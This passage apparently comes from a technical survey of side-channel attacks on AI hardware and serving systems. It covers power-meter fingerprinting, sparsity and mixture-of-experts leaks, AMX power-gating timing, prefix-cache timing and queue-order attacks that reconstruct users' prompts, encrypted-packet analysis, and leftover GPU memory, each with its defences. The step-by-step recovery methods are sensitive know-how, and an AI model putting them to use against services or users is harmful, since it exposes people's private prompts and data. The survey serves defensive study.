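Most of these attacks work only on small networks and need a probe within millimetres of the chip. These limits greatly reduce the threat to a data centre, but they matter less for a camera, a drone or a car, because the attacker can buy one, open it at home and record traces for weeks. NVIDIA responded to the Jetson attack by recommending that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access, but a company cannot prevent physical access to devices it sells to the public.

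Some attackers can also measure power remotely. If two customers share an FPGA, one can build a chain of logic gates and measure how far a signal travels along it in a clock cycle. When the other customer's circuit draws more current, the supply voltage drops and the gates slow down, so the signal travels less far. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that stole the inputs of neural networks on cloud FPGAs. The attack requires the provider to let several customers build circuits on the same chip, so it does not apply to rented GPUs, where customers cannot build circuits.

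GPUs have built-in power meters that software can read. Méndez Real and Salvador class this as intended leakage, because the manufacturer provides the readings to help people manage the hardware. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to study transformers on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. Any user could read its power and temperature without administrator rights. Some NVIDIA GPUs can be divided into isolated parts for different customers, but according to Chaudhuri and colleagues the sensors still measure the whole card, so each customer's readings also reflect the other customers' activity.

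They recorded 100 two-minute traces of each model and trained a classifier on most of them. For eight public language models, the classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Within two of the families, it also distinguished models by number of layers or attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) without error. With another program running on the GPU, it still identified the right family 89% of the time, but its accuracy within the two families fell to 92% and 87%.

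These percentages are similar to those for the Edge TPU but measure a different task. Kurian and colleagues could identify a network they had never seen, whereas this classifier picked one of eight models from its training data, which takes only three bits of information. Chaudhuri and colleagues also let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, which a customer on a busy machine could not do.

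The power meter, which gave about seven readings per second, is also far too slow to reveal weights as a probe does. A TPU v5e could run the 67-million-weight layer described earlier almost 1,800 times between two readings, so each reading combines many operations into one number. The meter can show how heavily a model loads the chip, which may be enough to recognise the model.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then built substitute models with the architecture they had identified. They used these models to make images with small changes designed to cause errors, and about 93% of the images also fooled the original vision models. They did not report results for substitutes with a different architecture, so it is unclear how much identifying the architecture helped.

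The restriction to known models is a serious limit if the victim runs a secret design, but matters much less if the victim runs an unmodified public model. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should turn off these readings for sensitive uses, including on GPUs divided among several customers, and that it was assessing how much of this information it could safely expose.

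## What leaks when the chip skips work it does not need?

A chip loses the protection of a fixed schedule when it skips work that a particular input does not need. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have lost this protection as developers found more efficient ways to run them.

An attacker can learn much more from seeing which weights the chip fetches than from measuring its running time. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and the chip skips every multiplication by zero. An attacker who measures only the layer's running time can at best count the nonzero activations. There are 4,097 possible counts, so one measurement reveals at most about 12 bits. An attacker who sees which weights the chip fetched also learns which activations are nonzero, which could reveal up to 4,096 bits. All the attacks below that reconstruct whole texts depend on seeing which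 parts of the network the chip used.

### Zeros in weights and activations

Zeros in the weights come from pruning and are the same for every input, so they can reveal information only about the model. Zeros in the activations change with the input, so they can also reveal the user's data.

Pruning hinders the memory-traffic attack described earlier, which inferred a layer's shape from the amount of data the chip read, for instance 36,864 bytes of weights. If the chip stores only the nonzero weights, the same layer might take up 5,000 bytes, and the attacker does not know how many zeros are missing. According to *SparseLock* (2023), the earlier attacks fail on sparse networks, but an attack called HuffDuff can steal these networks another way.

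HuffDuff (2023) exploits what *NeuroPlug* (2024) calls the boundary effect. At the edge of a convolutional layer the chip performs fewer multiplications, and how many fewer depends on the size of the kernel. An idealised example shows how this can give the kernel size away:

1. The attacker submits an image that is zero everywhere except for one pixel in the corner. A 3 by 3 kernel sliding over the image covers this pixel from 4 positions, and a 5 by 5 kernel covers it from 9. Each position can produce one nonzero output per channel.
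2. The chip writes only nonzero outputs to memory, so the attacker can estimate their number from the amount of traffic.
3. The attacker moves the pixel diagonally inwards, one step at a time. With the 3 by 3 kernel, the number of positions rises to 9 and stays there. With the 5 by 5 kernel, it rises to 16, then 25, and stays there.
4. Pruned weights turn some of these outputs into zeros, so the count itself is unreliable. But it should keep changing until the whole kernel fits inside the image. If it settles after one step, the kernel is 3 by 3, and if it settles after two, the kernel is 5 by 5.

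Timing can help a thief infer the number of channels in a layer. A chip that compresses its outputs must first check whether each one is zero, which takes longer for a larger layer even if most of its outputs are zero. *NeuroPlug* classifies HuffDuff as an attack that recovers only the architecture, so the thief would still have to train the weights.

Skipped activations can also leak information about the weights. According to Jo and colleagues, Hua, Zhang and Suh, who developed the 2018 memory-traffic attack, also used skipped zeros to find the ratio between a weight and the *bias*, a constant the network adds to each sum. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the bias is −1, and the attacker sets every input but one to zero. The output is then 0.5 times the remaining input, minus 1, and the chip replaces negative outputs with zero. As the attacker raises the input, an extra value appears in the memory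 traffic once the input passes 2, so the bias must be −2 times the weight. Repeating this for the other inputs gives all the weights for that output, up to one unknown scaling factor. This is far easier than power analysis because the attacker only has to detect whether a value is present.

*SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) uses timing to learn about the user's data, by predicting which class a small, sparsity-aware network has assigned to an input. Such an attack can work because inputs of the same class tend to activate similar features, and so leave similar numbers of zeros in each layer. An attacker can time many examples whose class is known and train a classifier on the timings. Identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, and the time of a single layer could carry 12 bits in the example above.

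### Networks that stop early

An *early-exit* network has an extra output partway through, and if that output's confidence is high enough, the chip skips the remaining layers. One such network has six layers and can stop after the second, so an easy image takes about a third of the work of a hard one.

The exit point therefore reveals how confident the network was. With two exits, this is at most one bit per input, but that bit can be sensitive because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. An attacker who has a particular record, such as a medical scan or a copyrighted text, can submit it and use the exit point to guess whether it was in the training data, an attack called *membership inference*. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that detected exits from the total response time, so an ordinary customer could carry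 them out over the internet.

The usual defence is to pad short computations with dummy instructions until all computations take the same time. This removes the speed gained by skipping work, but the arithmetic units are still idle during the padding, which saves some energy.

### Neurons that stay inactive

Besides attention, each block of a transformer contains a feed-forward network. It expands the numbers for a token into a larger set of values, applies a simple function to them and shrinks the result. In some models the function replaces negative values with zero, and most of the values, called neurons here, end up as zero. Jo and colleagues found that the average neuron in such models was active (nonzero) for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model. The weights that multiply an inactive neuron's value don't affect the result, so PowerInfer, a program for running language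 models, saves time by not reading them.

Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer on an Intel server, inside a *confidential virtual machine*, a trusted execution environment that hides a whole virtual computer from the machine it runs on. The server used Intel's TDX protection. The model ran on the CPU, without a GPU or other accelerator, but the researchers note that a probe on a memory bus could expose the same pattern. Their attacker controls the host's system software, as a dishonest cloud operator would, but has no physical access to the hardware and cannot send prompts to the model. The attacker also has a copy of the model's weights, which is realistic for a public model.

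TDX encrypts the virtual machine's memory but leaves the host in charge of managing it. The host can block a page of memory, which is 4 kilobytes, and then gets an alert when the virtual machine tries to use it. In Llama 2 7B, the weights that PowerInfer skips for one inactive neuron take up 8 kilobytes, or two pages. An alert for one of these pages therefore reveals that the neuron was active. The attack has four stages:

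1. While the model loads, the host watches which blocks of the disk the virtual machine reads and which new pages it fills. This gives the location of each neuron's weights.
2. Using public text, the attacker selects up to 100 neurons in the first block whose activity best distinguishes tokens from one another.
3. The host blocks these neurons' pages, along with pages of program code that PowerInfer uses once per token. Alerts from the code pages separate one token from the next, so the attacker obtains a pattern of active and inactive neurons for each token.
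4. Later, on another computer, the attacker reconstructs the text from the beginning. A copy of the model ranks all possible next tokens by likelihood. The attacker runs them through the first layer in that order, accepts the first one that produces the observed pattern and moves on to the next token.

Fifteen neurons have 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns, barely enough for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens even if every pattern were equally common. In practice, about 30 neurons were enough for most models, but OPT-6.7B, the sparsest of the five, needed 80 or more. A neuron that is active for 1.5% of tokens carries about 0.11 bits per token, while one that is active half the time carries 1 bit. Very high sparsity makes each neuron less informative, though a model has thousands of them.

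When the attacker monitored 100 neurons, the reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text that equals 1 for a perfect copy. This held for all five models and five datasets. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation. When the attacker monitored too few neurons, the mistakes were hard to spot because the attack chooses the most likely token that fits. With 40 neurons, it reconstructed the date 19 April 1984 in a prompt as 19 April 2001.

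Privately fine-tuning a public model gave little protection. When the researchers trained secret LoRA weights for each of five models and reconstructed the text using only the public weights, four models still scored above 0.98 with 200 neurons. Hiding part of the computation protected some models. When the most active half of the neurons ran on a GPU, out of the attacker's view, the text from three models remained fully readable, but the score for OPT-6.7B fell to 0.03.

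The attack's main limit is that many language models lack this kind of sparsity. Llama 2 and Gemma use smoother activation functions that rarely produce exact zeros, so Jo and colleagues modified PowerInfer to discard the smaller half of the values in each layer. A service that runs these models normally doesn't leak through skipped neurons. For services that do skip neurons, the attack is strong evidence that published weights help an attacker most when a single run reveals a lot.

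The simplest defence is to stop skipping work, but this gives up a speed-up that can reach a factor of two. Jo and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order of the weights in an encrypted model file, so that the host doesn't know which page belongs to which neuron. The order would stay the same between requests, so an attacker who could send prompts might work it out again. *Oblivious RAM*, which keeps moving data around in memory, would prevent this but adds more overhead. The attack also relies on knowing the weights, so keeping them secret would help, though the researchers think an attacker could often identify a public model or build a substitute for a private one.

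### Which experts did the chip use?

An operator can turn skipping off in PowerInfer, but in a mixture of experts it is part of the model's design, and the only way to avoid it is to run every expert and discard most of the results. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses 6 of its 64 experts for each token in each of 26 layers, so running all 64 would take more than ten times as much work in those experts.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, measured what these choices reveal about the user. During prefill, the program groups all the prompt's tokens by expert, so an attacker can only find out the *load*, meaning how many tokens each expert processed. During decode there is one token at a time, and the attacker can see exactly which experts it used. Ding and colleagues found two ways to observe each of these:

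| Processor | What the attacker measures | What it reveals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | The victim's use of the processor's caches, which shows when each expert starts and stops | Load | Correlation of 0.90 |
| GPU | The number of threads working for each expert, from NVIDIA's performance counters | Load | Correlation of 0.99 |
| CPU | The time to reload part of each expert after forcing it out of memory | Choice of experts | 99.2% |
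| GPU | The time to reach each expert's weights after clearing a cache of memory addresses | Choice of experts | 94.3% |

The last method uses the GPU's *translation lookaside buffer*, a small cache that records where recently used data are in memory. The attacker fills it with useless entries, waits for the victim to generate a token and then times an access to each expert's weights. A fast access means the victim has just used that expert. Each entry covers 32 megabytes and neighbouring experts share entries, so an inactive expert between two active ones sometimes appears active too.

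To turn these observations into text, the attacker first runs the same model on known texts and trains a classifier on the experts it uses. For health records written to a fixed template, the classifier identified the patient's illness, out of 116, in 99.8% of cases on both processors. Templates make this much easier, and the success rate was 56.5% for short free-form descriptions, even when the attacker knew the loads exactly. The attack recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. These results depended on suitable training texts, as a classifier trained on medical questions recovered only 67.8% of the tokens in answers to general prompts.

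The number of experts also made a large difference. TinyMixtral, a small model with four large experts per layer, leaked the illness in a short free-form prompt only 9.5% of the time. DeepSeek's models have many narrow experts, which makes the models efficient but also makes the experts' activity more specific to the topic.

Ding and colleagues assume the attacker has a lot of access. On a CPU, the attacker's program shares a processor core with the victim. On a GPU, it can read the performance counters, which did not require administrator rights in the experiment. To learn which experts the model chose, the program must also share the model's memory with the victim and stay synchronized with token generation. Malware on a personal computer might manage this, but two cloud customers who each load their own copy of a model would not normally share its memory. Other activity also interferes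 with the attack. With three more processes running the same model, the GPU attack identified 68.3% of the experts instead of 94.3%.

### How much information is in the choice of experts?

A router that picks 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible choices, so its choice can carry up to log₂(4.4 billion) ≈ 32 bits per token in every layer. Identifying one of 100,000 tokens takes only log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, so in theory the choice in a single layer can carry nearly twice the information needed.

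The real leak is smaller. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, did the same calculation for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. The upper bound is

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token,

where 35,960 is the number of ways to choose 4 experts from 32. This assumes that every combination is equally common. Using the actual frequencies, they estimated 206 bits. Even this is too high, because it adds up the layers as if they were independent, whereas the choice in one layer partly predicts the choice in another. Some of the information is also about the context, since the same word can go to different experts in different sentences.

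A stricter limit is that the routing cannot contain more information about a token than the token itself does, because the text determines the routing, apart from small rounding effects. With gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens, that is at most 17.6 bits per token, and less in ordinary prose, where many words are predictable. How much the routing reveals depends on whether different tokens lead to sufficiently different routes.

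The experts a model selects for each token mostly reveal the text. Nuriyev and Kulp trained one decoder to guess each token from its own experts, and it was right 63.1% of the time. A second decoder, which used the experts for all 32 tokens of a passage together, recovered 91.2% of the tokens. Both decoders received exact records of the expert choices in all 24 layers, taken from a copy of the model that the researchers controlled. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker could recover with perfect routing records, but it doesn't establish how to obtain them. The researchers also did not systematically test long passages, or test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another.

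A busy service would hide much of this from an attacker who watches the hardware. Suppose a chip generates a token for each of 256 users in one batch, and the router picks 8 of 64 experts for every token, evenly and independently. The chance that a particular expert receives no tokens is (7/8)^256, less than one in a hundred trillion. The attacker then learns nothing from seeing which experts ran, and each expert's load combines tokens from all 256 users. These attacks are therefore most dangerous for models that serve one person at a time. However, Jo and colleagues cite other attacks that exploit batching, in which one user manipulates the routing to make the model drop, or even leak, other users' tokens.

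### Matrix units that power down when idle

The chip's power management can also cause leaks of this kind. Intel's AMX is a small accelerator for matrix multiplication inside the cores of recent Xeon server processors. To save energy, it shuts down in stages when no program is using it. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting delay in *GATEBLEED*, a shorter article on the 2025 attack. When AMX has just been used, a matrix instruction takes about 50 clock cycles. As the idle time grows, the delay rises to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles. The shutdown lowers the processor's power draw from 142 watts to about 138.5.

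A program that shares a core with the victim can run a single matrix instruction and time it. If the instruction runs fast, the victim used AMX recently. This defeats the padding described above for early-exit networks, because dummy instructions take time but leave AMX idle. In the six-layer network that could stop after its second layer, the attack distinguished early exits from full runs with 99.72% accuracy. It also determined with 99% accuracy whether an image had been in the training data.

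The results for language models depend more on how the researchers built the test. They trained a transformer with two experts, one 24 layers deep and the other between 10 and 22. The attack always identified which expert was used when the two differed by at least eight layers. Its accuracy fell to 69% with a difference of three layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, with a difference of two. It would probably fail on models such as DeepSeek's, whose experts are all the same size. The researchers could also tell with 81% accuracy whether a sentence had been in the training data, but they had designed the model to send most training sentences to the smaller expert. They describe both results as upper bounds.

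Kalyanapu and colleagues claim that GATEBLEED also bypasses differentially private training. This is doubtful, because such training limits how much any one record can influence the trained weights, and therefore the record's influence on anything the chip does with those weights, including when it stops. Their argument is much stronger for defences that only hide or round the model's confidence scores, since the attack never uses those scores.

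The time AMX takes to multiply matrices can also depend on the values in them. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that measures this delay while the unit is in its lowest power state to learn how sparse the matrices are.

Another version of GATEBLEED works over a network and can read data unrelated to AI. It requires a server with the Spectre flaw, which lets an attacker make the processor briefly run instructions it should not. The attacker arranges for one of these instructions to wake AMX only if a secret bit is 1, then sends an ordinary request and measures the response time. This leaks 0.067 bits per second, so reading a 128-bit key would take about half an hour.

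Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers in June 2024. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, the update removes only the two deepest power stages, so the membership attack still works. Keeping AMX switched on all the time would close the leak but use up to 12% more power. Forcing every use to start from the powered-down state would also close it but make programs run 35% longer. Resetting the unit whenever the processor switches between programs has less overhead, typically 2% to 9% more power, and stops the attacks on models but not the network attack.

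### Inputs that leave nothing to skip

An attacker can also waste the chip's time and energy by sending inputs that let it skip as little work as possible, which researchers call *sponge examples*. A white-box attacker can search for them on a private copy of the model. A black-box attacker can try many inputs and keep the slowest, because the timing differences that leak a user's data also reveal which inputs make the chip do the most work.

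The possible damage depends on how much work the chip normally skips. An image that never makes the six-layer network confident enough to exit early goes through all six layers, three times as many as one that exits after the second. Jo and colleagues cite a 32% reduction in computation from skipping inactive neurons in OPT-6.7B. An input that activated every neuron would raise the work to 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times the usual amount. In both cases, an attacker can at most force the chip to do the work of a network that skips nothing, plus the small amount of work needed to check what could be skipped.

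In a mixture of experts, every token uses the same number of experts, so an attacker can hardly change the total amount of arithmetic but can try to distribute it unevenly. Suppose a model has 64 experts, eight on each of eight chips, and each token uses eight experts. If a batch of crafted prompts sent every token to the eight experts on one chip, that chip would have eight times its usual load while the other seven sat idle. This is a worst case, and an attacker who shares the batch with many ordinary users would have much less effect.

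Such inputs mostly raise a cloud service's costs and slow its answers. On a battery-powered device, they drain the battery faster. If a self-driving car's vision network usually stops early, its designers might plan around the average running time. A scene that forces the network through every layer could then delay the decision to brake. Designers can avoid this by planning for the full network's running time. Skipping layers then still saves energy, but it doesn't shorten the car's worst-case reaction time.

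## What does generating text token by token reveal?

A language model runs once for every token of its answer, so anyone who can time the answer learns roughly how long it is. An image classifier runs once per image and overwrites its activations when it processes the next one, but many language model services keep the KV cache for minutes or hours after answering in case another prompt can use it. Requests from many customers also wait in one queue and run in the same batches.

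Attacks on token-by-token generation often need less access than the attacks on skipped neurons and experts, which mostly needed control of the host or a program on the victim's machine. Several attacks on language model services need only a customer account, and others need only a view of the victim's encrypted internet traffic.

### Prompts that begin alike

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 1,000 tokens, the first 1,000 entries in their KV caches are identical, so the server can compute them once and use them for both. This is called *prefix caching*. It saves a lot of work because prompts to the same application often start with the same long instructions. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that reusing 1,024 cached tokens saved about 68 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion weights on an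 L40S, a data-centre GPU.

If customers share the cache, one who gets an unusually fast first token can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This lets an attacker guess a prompt piece by piece. Suppose a clinic's chatbot puts a patient's answers to five questions into a fixed template, and each question has ten possible answers. An attacker who could only check complete forms would need up to 10⁵ = 100,000 guesses. With a shared cache, the attacker tries the ten answers to the first question, each followed by random text, until the first token arrives faster. The attacker keeps that answer and repeats the process for the next question, so the whole form takes at most 5 × 10 = 50 guesses. The attack on AES also reduced the number of guesses by solving for one byte of the key at a time.

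Many servers make this harder by storing the cache in blocks and reusing only complete ones. A block holds 16 tokens in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 128 at OpenAI. If two answers fall in the same block, the attacker has to guess them together, which takes up to 100 attempts instead of 20. Wrong guesses also enter the cache, so a repeated guess may look right only because it matches the attacker's own earlier attempt.

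In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) tried this on a simulated medical service with a six-field form. In a prompt of 800 tokens, each additional cached block shortened the prefill by only about 2%, but 97% of the time their timing model still identified which fields matched. With the attack limited to five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a realistic amount of cache memory, the best method recovered the patient's disease history exactly in 62% of cases, and another recovered the complete form in 12.5%. Without those limits, the best rates were 67.5% for disease history and 49% for the complete form. The attack couldn't show which patient had filled in the form.

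### Reading a prompt from the order of replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, found a clearer signal than response time. SGLang, another serving program, could match cached text one token at a time and by default moved requests with the longest match to the front of the queue. Their attack, PromptPeek, recovers one token per round:

1. The attacker already knows the first few tokens of a prompt. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next tokens.
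2. The attacker sends a group of dummy requests, which consist of the known tokens plus an implausible one such as a percent sign. They keep the server busy, so later requests have to queue, and they leave their own text in the cache.
3. The attacker sends the candidates, followed by more dummies.
4. The dummies now match the cache up to their last token. A candidate matches equally far only if the victim's prompt continues with that token. The server therefore answers a correct candidate between the two groups of dummies, and wrong ones after both.

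Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 99% for recovering a user's input when the template was known, 98% for recovering the template when the input was known, and 95% for recovering whole prompts with no prior knowledge. These figures count partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 90% of simple instructions, 78% of role-playing prompts, and 31% of prompts from a commercial marketplace, which contained emojis and typos. The tests had a single victim and no other users.

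The number of guesses an attacker needs depends mostly on how predictable the text is. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten candidates, but the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093, or 24 when the attacker had some background knowledge. In one prompt with a known template, 60 requests revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes an attack based on response times that needs a similar number of queries on average. In a simulation, it recovered 91.5% of tokens with about 119 queries for each.

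Wu and colleagues list three conditions for such attacks: the cache must keep the victim's prompt long enough, the attacker must be able to tell whether a request matched, and the service must let one customer send many requests. In their simulation, the first condition began to fail above 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second, because new prompts pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. The attacker's requests must also reach the GPU that holds the victim's cache, which was certain in an experiment with one GPU.

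### Does it work on real services?

Shared caches were common in commercial services when these attacks appeared. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed responses from 17 providers in autumn 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared at least one model's cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them. The audit also revealed part of the secret architecture of an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers. The model used prefix caching, which works only if the processing of each token depends on no later tokens.

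Even with a shared cache, other customers' traffic can hide the difference in response time. On a server with real users, Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, found that the gap between cached and uncached responses fell from 0.78 standard deviations under ordinary traffic to 0.21 after two extra programs began sending requests. An attacker would then need many more measurements. Sun and Xiao also found that the difference was small relative to normal variation. On a busy server, caching a 1,024-token text changed the typical response time by at most 16 milliseconds, while response times varied by 43 to 91 milliseconds.

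But they also found a way around it, by timing other requests in the queue. Serving programs work in steps, and in each step the GPU processes waiting requests in order, up to a fixed number of tokens, for instance 2,048. Suppose the attacker sends a request with a 1,024-token text that the victim may have used, plus 48 new tokens, and then a second request with 2,000 unrelated tokens. If the text is cached, the GPU has 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens left to process and finishes both requests in one step. If it isn't, the GPU has 3,072 tokens to process, and the second request finishes one step later, or about 150 milliseconds. Delaying the reply to the first request would not hide the difference.

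On a busy server, the attacker surrounds the suspected text with dozens of small requests and counts how many steps they take. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic from Microsoft's cloud at up to half of one server's capacity. In a single attempt, the attacker could detect cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an *advantage* (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) of at least 0.98. With four servers, the advantage for 1,024-token texts fell to between 0.60 and 0.71, even though the system sent matching prompts to the same server.

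This attack can only confirm that a text the attacker already has, such as a leaked document or a company's confidential instructions, is cached, so it does not reconstruct an unknown prompt. False alarms make up a larger share of positive results when most guesses are wrong. If only one candidate in 1,000 is cached, the measurements imply only that at least 14% of positive results are correct.

Providers that keep each customer's cache separate can still leak information through *relays*, companies that resell access to many models. A relay often sends all its customers' prompts through one account, so the provider treats them as one customer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source relay programs, and all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts when the two customers shared an account. On the commercial relay OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 popular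 models they considered had the same leak on at least one route.

An attacker doesn't need to measure timing when the provider reports the number of cached tokens for billing. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues used this number to recover a secret they had planted from a second account. The secret had eight words, each chosen from four known options, which gives 65,536 possible sequences. Testing one word at a time took 32 decisions and 258 requests, including control measurements. With 2,048 possible words per position, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests, so rate limits would matter much more.

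### Drafts and encrypted packets

During decode, the chip spends most of its time reading weights, so checking five tokens takes hardly longer than generating one. *Speculative decoding* takes advantage of this by having a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first wrong one and adds one token from the large model. With four drafted tokens, each pass produces between one and five tokens. A stock phrase may come out five tokens at a time, while an unusual name may come out one at a time.

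Most chatbots send new tokens to the user as soon as they are ready. Encryption hides the content of each packet, but someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi network, can still see its size and timing. If each packet contains the tokens from one pass, its size indicates how many drafts were correct. With five possible counts, each pass reveals at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so 50 passes could reveal up to 116 bits. The real amount is lower because some counts are much more common than others, but identifying one of a thousand known prompts takes only 10 bits.

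Packet sizes leaked information even without drafts. According to Zheng and colleagues, an earlier attack partly reconstructed encrypted answers from the length of each token. Padding all tokens to the same size stops that attack but leaves the number of tokens per packet visible. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an observer could still recognise prompts and responses with more than 50% accuracy after this padding. It also describes an attack by Carlini and Nasr that used the time between packets from GPT-4 and Claude, which is more sensitive to network delays than packet size.

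An observer may want to know only the topic of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of encrypted packets from 28 language models. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. *Whisper Leak* reports that even at this ratio, for many of the models, every conversation flagged as being about money laundering was, although the classifier found only 5% to 20% of them. That would be enough for a government that wanted to find some of the people asking about a forbidden subject. Random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it.

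Drafting also lets an attacker slow the service down. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs that make the large model reject the small model's drafts. In the example with four drafts, rejecting all of them would reduce the output from as many as five tokens per pass to one. As with the sponge examples described earlier, most of the harm comes from losing an efficiency gain the operator had counted on.

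### Data left behind in GPU memory

LeftoverLocals, a 2024 attack, read a victim's data directly from memory instead of inferring it from timing. Groups of GPU threads share a small, fast on-chip memory, called local memory, for the tile they are working on. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, of the security firm Trail of Bits, found that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. In their attack, a program on the same GPU repeatedly copied whatever the victim's program had left there.

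On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, this leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran the attacker's code, or 181 megabytes over one answer from a model with 7 billion weights. The attacker also had to know the model. They could then pick out the numbers entering its last layer, run that layer themselves and read the answer as the victim's model generated it. As with skipped neurons, the attacker needed the model's public weights to recover text from the partial data that leaked.

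The researchers found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in those from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm. Apple fixed it in its A17 and M3 chips, but some older devices, including the M2 MacBook Air, were still vulnerable when the researchers published. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for their software or firmware. AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory and lets only one program run on the GPU at a time.

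### Neighbours who compete for the same hardware

Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Programs that share a link can slow each other down even when neither can read the other's data. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) used these delays to send messages between two cooperating programs at over 70 kilobits per second, with an error rate of 4.78%. A real victim does not cooperate, so this speed mainly shows that the delays are easy to measure. Without cooperation, the attack could still distinguish 18 scientific and deep learning applications within one virtual machine. It also worked between virtual machines on Google Cloud, where the target was the 3D graphics program Blender.

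Dividing a GPU into isolated parts does not remove all of these channels. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrates a leak between such parts on processors that tightly integrate a GPU with a CPU and move pages of data between their memories in hardware. It also notes that defences that watch the GPU's performance counters would probably miss an attacker in another part, because each part has its own counters.

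The evidence here is weaker than for shared caches. These attacks show that isolation is incomplete and can reveal which program is running, but they did not recover anyone's prompt. Contention may be more useful to attackers for disrupting a service. Sun and Xiao cite an attack in which the attacker uses the delays between their own tokens to estimate how full the KV cache is, and therefore when a flood of requests would do the most damage. Tenants who share memory may also be able to use Rowhammer to flip bits in each other's data.

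### Is this only a problem of serving software?

Much of this leakage can be prevented. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces PromptPeek, InputSnatch and a third attack to a single design choice, which is that the server looks up cached text regardless of who sent it. If the lookup also includes a secret value for each customer, called a *salt*, one customer's guesses can never match another's prompts. Clearing local memory between programs fixes LeftoverLocals just as directly.

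Separating every customer's cache completely can slow responses and raise costs. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that isolation increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% for a model with 14 billion weights under moderate load. Sun and colleagues estimated that it would make input tokens 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive for applications with long standard instructions. They found that the cost rose by only 1.7% to 2.5% if customers shared only instructions that the operator had verified as public, and everything from the first private token onwards was kept separate. Relays would have to pass each customer's identity to the provider in a form that the provider enforces, but none of the providers the researchers tested offered this.

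A provider might prefer to keep sharing cached private text and hide the difference in reply times. Mirage detects customers who try many continuations of the same sensitive text and delays their replies so that they look uncached, while the GPU moves on to other work. With this defense, three published attacks did little better than guessing. Mirage probably would not stop the attack that times other requests in the queue, because that attack needs only one attempt and detects the GPU time that Mirage saves.

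Sun and Xiao prove that this problem is more general. If customers cannot detect at all whether their text was cached, they cannot be getting faster service because of it. If the provider allows a small leak, ε, the benefit a customer gets from text sent by k other accounts is at most proportional to kε. The provider can still save computing for itself, but whatever salt or scheduling rule it uses, any speed-up that customers notice also gives them information about each other.

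Contention comes from sharing hardware, and giving each customer a separate GPU may not be enough to prevent it. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) found a timing leak between two GPUs that had no NVLink connection but used the same host computer's memory. Giving each customer a separate machine would remove such channels, but each fetched weight could no longer be used for many customers' conversations at once. With a single customer's conversation instead of a batch of about 270, the grid of the TPU v5e described earlier would work about 0.4% of the time.

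## How few bits must change to break a network?

One flipped bit can ruin a language model with billions of weights, even though neural networks usually tolerate random errors. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan reduced the accuracy of another classifier, ResNet-18, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 selected bits out of 93 million, whereas flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than 1%.

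Random bit flips do less damage than chosen ones partly because their effects tend to cancel out. Suppose each of 100 flips raises or lowers the network's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answers are, by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, but if an attacker picks only flips that raise the loss, it is 100 × 0.01 = 1. In practice the gap is much wider, because some bits change a number far more than others and some numbers matter far more to the network.

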